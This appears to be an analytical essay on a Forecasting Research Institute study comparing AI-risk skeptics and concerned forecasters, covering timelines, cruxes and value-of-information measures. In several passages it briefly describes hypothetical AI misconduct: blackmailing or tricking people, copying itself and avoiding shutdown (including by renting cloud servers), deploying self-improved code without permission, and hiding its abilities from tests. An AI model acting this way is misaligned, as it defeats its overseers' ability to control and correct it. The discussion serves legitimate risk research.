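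The postmortem answers showed a similar difference between superforecasters and AI experts. The skeptics' average risk is about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2100 and 0.12 in the following century, so earlier AGI could raise their forecast for this century just by adding years of exposure. The concerned group's average risk falls from about 0.45 points a year before 2100 to 0.03 afterward. They seem to expect one dangerous transition, followed by safety for survivors. Delaying that transition past 2100 would lower their forecast for this century, but it would lower their thousand-year total only if people used the time to make the transition safer.

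During the debate, Pascal, a concerned participant (all names are pseudonyms), guessed that the concerned group saw this century as unusually risky, while the skeptics expected similar risk in each of the next few centuries. Blake, a skeptic, agreed that timing mattered. Blake gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.2% chance, but had given extinction by 2200 a 4% chance on another forecasting platform. The 4% may include causes other than AI.

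However, some of the agreement over a thousand years comes from grouping very different harms together. When FRI asked about each outcome before 2100 separately, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for instance through a global surveillance state (4% against 2%). Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% risk before 2100 comes from outcomes that humanity would survive. FRI asked only about the outcomes as a group for the later periods, so the skeptics' 12% and 20% may include very little risk of extinction.

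The dates deserve even less confidence. Most evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some questions, but were much less accurate than over short periods. Nobody has tested forecasts for 2450, and many participants said their long-range numbers were very uncertain.

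### The skeptics' reasons for a long delay

The skeptics expected AI to have trouble acting in the physical world, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and handling objects are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. An AI that outperformed people at nearly all mental work might therefore still lack the robots it needed to control resources or kill people. Concerned participants replied that AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, and could do a lot of damage through computer systems alone.

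Skeptics also expected companies to take a long time to put AI to use. Self-driving cars had shown that the last few difficult situations can hold up a technology for years, and an AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks may still need people for the rest. The skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that AI this capable would exist by 2100 without anyone deploying it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason, while the concerned group gave 4%. Some concerned participants still took the argument seriously, and one of them, Quentin, said the delay in integrating AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

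The most detailed exchange was about whether AI would speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that many technologies help improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Computer chips help engineers design better chips, for example, and trucks carry truck parts. Kim also doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. Kim argued that the labs employ only a few hundred of the world's millions of very able people because hiring more would cost too much. AI researchers that cost as much as human ones would therefore change little.

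Xander, from the concerned group, answered that AI researchers would be far cheaper, and that labs couldn't easily find and train thousands more people even if they had the money. New data centres could also add digital workers much faster than a human population can grow, since each human generation takes about twenty years. Dean, another skeptic, replied that data centres and chip factories take years to build, and that a merely human-level AI couldn't remove those limits immediately.

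Their disagreement matters for the preparation claim because it concerns how much time will pass between the first clear signs of danger and the danger itself. If Kim and Dean are right, people could have a long time to make AI safer after those signs appear, even if AGI arrives early. If Xander is right, nearly all the preparation has to happen before AGI, so the arrival date matters much more. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Stella, a concerned participant, gave the strongest version of Kim and Dean's view. She said that if progress is smooth, no AI will be much smarter than all the others, and many AI systems may have an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over.

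These reasons could easily explain a delay of a few decades, but 2450 is 350 years after the date by which skeptics were 90% sure of very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the length of this gap as an open question. The late date may partly reflect doubt that displacement will ever happen, since some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, or people and AI to merge gradually. Anyone who thinks displacement is only slightly more likely than not to ever happen will name a very late date for it, even if they think it would come soon after AGI if it came at all.

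### Explosive growth as a good or bad sign

FRI also asked how likely transformative growth was by 2070, meaning a jump of more than 15% in world output, which is also how the postmortem survey defined TAI. The skeptics' median forecast was 2%, and the concerned group's was 43%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

Across all 22 participants, the forecasts of growth and of existential catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72. But FRI had picked two groups at opposite ends of the debate, so anything else they disagreed about would also correlate with their risk forecasts. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that people fear AI because they expect it to transform the economy quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues got very different results when they asked each participant how growth would change their own forecast.

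| Effect of transformative growth on the risk by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| No change | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk at 60% with very fast economic growth and 13.9% without it. Vincent argued that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world probably have a lot in common, so such growth would be a sign that dangerous capabilities exist. But Vincent didn't think slower growth would show that they don't, because businesses adopt technology slowly and growth might still look gradual when AI was already very dangerous.

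Stella gave nearly opposite answers, 1% with growth above 15% and 19.8% without it. The question's definition of growth excluded production by AI that humans don't control, so Stella reasoned that such growth would mean people had built extremely powerful AI and kept it under control. For a catastrophe to follow, their methods of control would have to fail on a later system, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help find better methods. A war between countries with powerful AI could still cause a catastrophe, but Stella thought such scenarios were contrived.

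Both arguments are reasonable. Vincent's is about how capable AI is, while Stella's relies heavily on a definition that assumes human control. Xander made the related point that a year of such growth would almost certainly mean superintelligent AI had existed for a while without killing everyone. Catastrophes that strike before the economy takes off all count as scenarios without growth, which makes growth look safer. The same effect may help explain why the tournament's AI experts later gave a lower risk of extinction when they assumed TAI (3%) than when they assumed AGI (6%).

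The skeptics were also divided. If growth took off, Ash's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%. Flint, one of the four who saw no effect, thought that extinction would come from AI with the wrong goals and couldn't see what growth had to do with it.

Six of the concerned group's eleven members regarded explosive growth as a good sign, but the group medians don't show this, because the median risk is higher with growth (26%) than without it (19.75%). The skeptics' median is 0.5% with growth and 0.1% without. Even if everyone assumed explosive growth, the concerned group's median forecast would be about fifty times the skeptics', so different expectations about growth can explain only part of the disagreement.

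Participants spent about an hour on this question, compared with ten minutes on most others. The extra time can make a large difference. When FRI asked how risky AI would be if it had already caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour.

### Different starting points

FRI concluded that part of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. They thought AI would kill everyone only if a long chain of specific events went wrong, and that such chains rarely happen. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They thought a long chain of events would have to go right for humanity to survive.

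Teshi, a concerned participant, called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". If survival is the default, people can deal with problems as they appear, and slow change gives them time to do so. If failure is the default, a delay helps only if people use it to solve specific problems, such as how to give AI safe goals.

The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real examples of dangerous behaviour. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this is a general difference in worldview. One commenter noted that the institute hadn't shown that the concerned group reasons this way about anything except AI. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while the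 other side can point to the past.

A third commenter accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had not persuaded people whom FRI had chosen partly for their forecasting records. That is a fair reason for doubt, but the skeptics earned those records on short-run questions, where it is usually safe to assume slow change. That assumption may be much less reliable for a technology that both groups expect to outperform people at almost all mental work by 2100.

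## Which events by 2030 would change minds, and what they say about pace

FRI asked the two groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Some of what divides the groups should become visible much sooner than that. Several cruxes concern how fast AI progresses, and these are the study's closest evidence on whether earlier AGI is more dangerous.

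### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI also considered suggestions from AI experts in another of its projects. In three rounds, held every two weeks, staff turned some of the most promising ideas into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI then wrote four questions with more care, on explosive economic growth, US regulation of AI, disasters caused by AI, and dangerous abilities in AI models. Participants spent about an hour on each of these and explained their reasons. Every question except the one on growth resolves by the end of 2030.

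Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the "if no" figures below from each participant's other forecasts. Of the 647 sets of answers, they dropped six that were still inconsistent after FRI asked for corrections and seven that implied catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the event didn't happen.

### Value of information

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to matter if it does. FRI combined the two in one number, the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. It measures the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a forecast moves from *q* to *p*, the divergence is:

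D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₁₀(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₁₀((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

VOI is the average of the divergences for "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each answer. In FRI's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a crux a 35% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. The divergence is 0.0080 for "yes" and 0.0027 for "no", so:

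VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

The most informative question possible would be whether AI causes a catastrophe, because the answer would move Alice to 0% or 100%. For someone at 20%, that question has a VOI of 0.217. Alice's crux has 2.08% of that VOI, about the same percentage as the concerned group's best cruxes.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The raw divergence is still smaller for the first move (0.00017 against 0.0015). The first move counts for more only when divergence is expressed as a share of the maximum (about 5% against 0.8%), so that share is a better guide to what would change a skeptic's mind.

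Apart from explosive growth, the concerned group's most informative crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Alignment researchers study how to give AI the goals its makers intend. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance, and their median forecast was 6% if it happened and 32% if it didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One of them, Gus, said that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they couldn't convince Gus now, a later change in their views might not either.

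The skeptics' best crux was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the risk at 5% or more. The median skeptic's forecast would be 1% if so and 0.02% if not. The concerned group's forecast would also change, to 28% if so and 17% if not, so they trust superforecasters more than the skeptics trust alignment researchers.

Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth, often treated as a sign of how fast AI is advancing, would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, or thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising.

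### The crux that would most reduce the disagreement

The answer to a question can inform both sides and still leave them just as far apart, so FRI also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI compared their current disagreement with their disagreement after a "yes" and after a "no", weighting each answer by a probability between the two people's own estimates. A negative VOD means the answer is expected to move them further apart.

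The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, called ARC Evals in 2023, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median skeptic gave that conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. This question, counted together with a ten-minute version of it, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best crux was the top one for only seven pairs.

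FRI illustrates its effect with the median pair, Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned).

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Their forecasts are 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. With a combined 22% chance of "yes", the expected gap is about 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%. FRI reports a 5.35% reduction in divergence but applies that percentage to the gap in points, which gives 21.48 and slightly overstates the change.

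So the two sides would move closer mainly because concerned participants would worry less if several more years passed without these abilities appearing. The gap can be expected to narrow this way only if the skeptic is at least partly right about the odds. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to lower their own forecast on average. If Blake's 15% is correct, the expected gap falls by about 8%. Weighting the two equally is reasonable, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, though the experts did better on AI.

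The skeptics would learn much more if the event happened. Their median forecast was 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. Kim's forecast would rise from 0.02% to 5%, because even if most AGI were safe, a single self-copying system with a hidden goal could be extremely dangerous. If the skeptics thought the event as likely as the concerned group did, its median value of information (VOI) for them would be about 120 times as high.

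Eight of the eleven concerned participants would become more worried after a "yes", and three would become less worried. Xander started at 35% and added 10 points "for shorter timelines". This is the study's most direct statement that an earlier date raises the risk, but Xander didn't explain whether the reason was less time to prepare or more years of exposure. Zoe would be a bit less worried, because finding these abilities by 2030 would mean people were testing AI very well. Riley thought the finding would shorten timelines but also make a good policy response more likely, and was unsure of the net effect.

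Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass the tests would usually be clever enough to hide its abilities or take over, so an AI that openly showed its abilities would probably have safe goals. The same finding could make one person think AGI had come too early and another think the hardest safety problem had been solved.

No crux closes much of the gap, because it would be logically inconsistent for a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% to see more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. Several cruxes together might close more of it, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how people would respond to combinations. The events are also probably related. An AI that can copy itself is more likely to exist if AI can also write better AI, so adding up the effects of separate cruxes would count some of the same evidence twice.

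### Faster and slower progress

Five of the ten-minute questions are about the pace of AI or are signs of it:

- **Fast efficiency gains:** the computing power needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month.
- **AI writes better AI:** without being asked, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission.
- **Six-month pause:** enforced international agreements stop research on AI capabilities for at least six months.
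- **Investment collapse:** annual corporate investment in AI worldwide falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less.
- **Novel mathematics:** AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900.

The table gives median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
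|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast efficiency gains | 32% | 23% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| AI writes better AI | 30% | 21% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Six-month pause | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Investment collapse | 10% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Novel mathematics | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

In the first four rows, faster progress goes with more risk and slower progress with less. Individual answers mostly fit this pattern. All eight concerned participants who considered a scenario in which AI writes better AI would become more worried if it happened, and seven of eight would become less worried after a pause. The skeptics' forecasts would change by only fractions of a percentage point, though fast efficiency gains would triple their median.

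Novel mathematics seems to be an exception, since the concerned group's median forecast is lower if AI solves a famous problem. But FRI's count of individual answers shows seven of eight concerned participants becoming more worried and one less. One person who drops from near the top of the group to near the bottom can pull the median down even if everyone else moves up slightly. The count may also contain errors, because it shows all seven concerned participants who answered about a war between major powers becoming less worried, although the group's median forecast doubles in that case. The lower median is therefore weak evidence that solving a famous problem would reassure the concerned group.

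These answers could support the preparation claim, but they could also be explained without it. Suppose the danger is a constant yearly risk that starts when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world, which the concerned group's median answer put in 2045. Suppose also that AI this capable has an 88% chance of arriving by 2100, the group's figure for AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The group's 23% risk without fast efficiency gains then implies a risk of about 0.55% a year once the danger starts. If fast gains made this AI certain to arrive and brought its arrival forward to 2030, the risk by 2100 would be 32%, which matches the group's answer even though AI would be no more dangerous in any given year. The calculation probably overstates the effect of extra years, since the group expected most of the danger to come in one transition. But it shows that more years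 of exposure and a higher chance of arrival could explain a lot of the rise.

Delay alone can't explain how much a pause changes the forecasts. On the same assumptions, a six-month delay would lower the risk by 2100 by only about 0.2 points, whereas the concerned group's forecast is 13 points lower with a pause than without one. The most likely explanation is that governments able to agree on a pause and enforce it would also take AI risk seriously and be able to cooperate on other safety measures. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants treated a pause as evidence of such conditions. The answers therefore don't show how much good a pause would do if governments were otherwise no more cooperative.

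An investment collapse would also matter mainly as a sign that AI had disappointed investors and that AGI was further off. The skeptics already placed most of the danger after 2100, and a slowdown would make them more confident of that. This reasoning is an example of the exposure claim, or of the arrival claim if AGI never comes.

Two events that bear directly on preparation would each change the concerned group's forecast by more than 20 points, compared with about nine for either sign of faster progress. Their forecast was 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution, and 24% if not. It was 40% if major powers fought a declared war lasting a year, which would presumably make cooperation on safety much harder, and 19% if they did not. All eleven members of the group would become less worried if the US government adopted at least five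 of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. These answers fit the preparation claim well. If a solution to alignment removes most of the danger, an extra decade is valuable insofar as it makes a solution more likely. However, a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether there was a solution, so part of the effect reflects their trust in their own experts.

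These results come from quick forecasts by about eight concerned participants and nine or ten skeptics per question. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample to test how much chance affected the results, only a few of the highest-ranked cruxes stayed reliably near the top. The directions in the table are more reliable than the sizes.

### What would settle the cruxes

Another ten-minute crux is whether an AI in 2030 will forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters on 100 standard questions. AI has made progress towards this. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ordinary questions in FRI's ForecastBench, but the crux is harder because the AI has to beat a team. The concerned group's median forecast would be 26% if the AI beats the team and 21% if it doesn't, and the skeptics' would be 0.20% and 0.10%.

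The mathematics crux formally resolves only when a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of a solution.

In 2023, the concerned group gave this a 10% chance by 2030 and the skeptics gave it 20%, so on this question the skeptics expected faster progress. Neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much. The question's VOI was 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

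The investment crux requires a fall of at least 75% from the 2021 level, so an ordinary slowdown in spending wouldn't count.

The crux about AI writing better AI combines fast progress with a loss of control. The AI has to write the software without being asked and deploy it without permission, so AI that speeds up research at its developers' request wouldn't count, however much it helped. Participants' forecasts therefore don't measure how much fast, authorised AI research would worry people.

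The efficiency crux requires a sudden jump in at least one major area of AI. A 100-fold improvement spread over a year or two wouldn't count, although the total progress would be the same.

No international pause is in force. A voluntary pause by companies, or an enforced one shorter than six months, wouldn't meet the criterion.

The METR crux requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, in real conditions or close simulations of them. The third, avoiding shutdown, may be hard to judge. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI could pass the shutdown test by renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that was switched off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters. Breaking into secure clusters is much harder, so the answer could decide whether the crux happens by 2030.

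The crux about alignment researchers depends only on what the five researchers say about their own estimates. If fewer than three say their estimates have halved, the concerned group's median forecast for 2100 would be 32%, the highest "if no" figure of any crux in the study.
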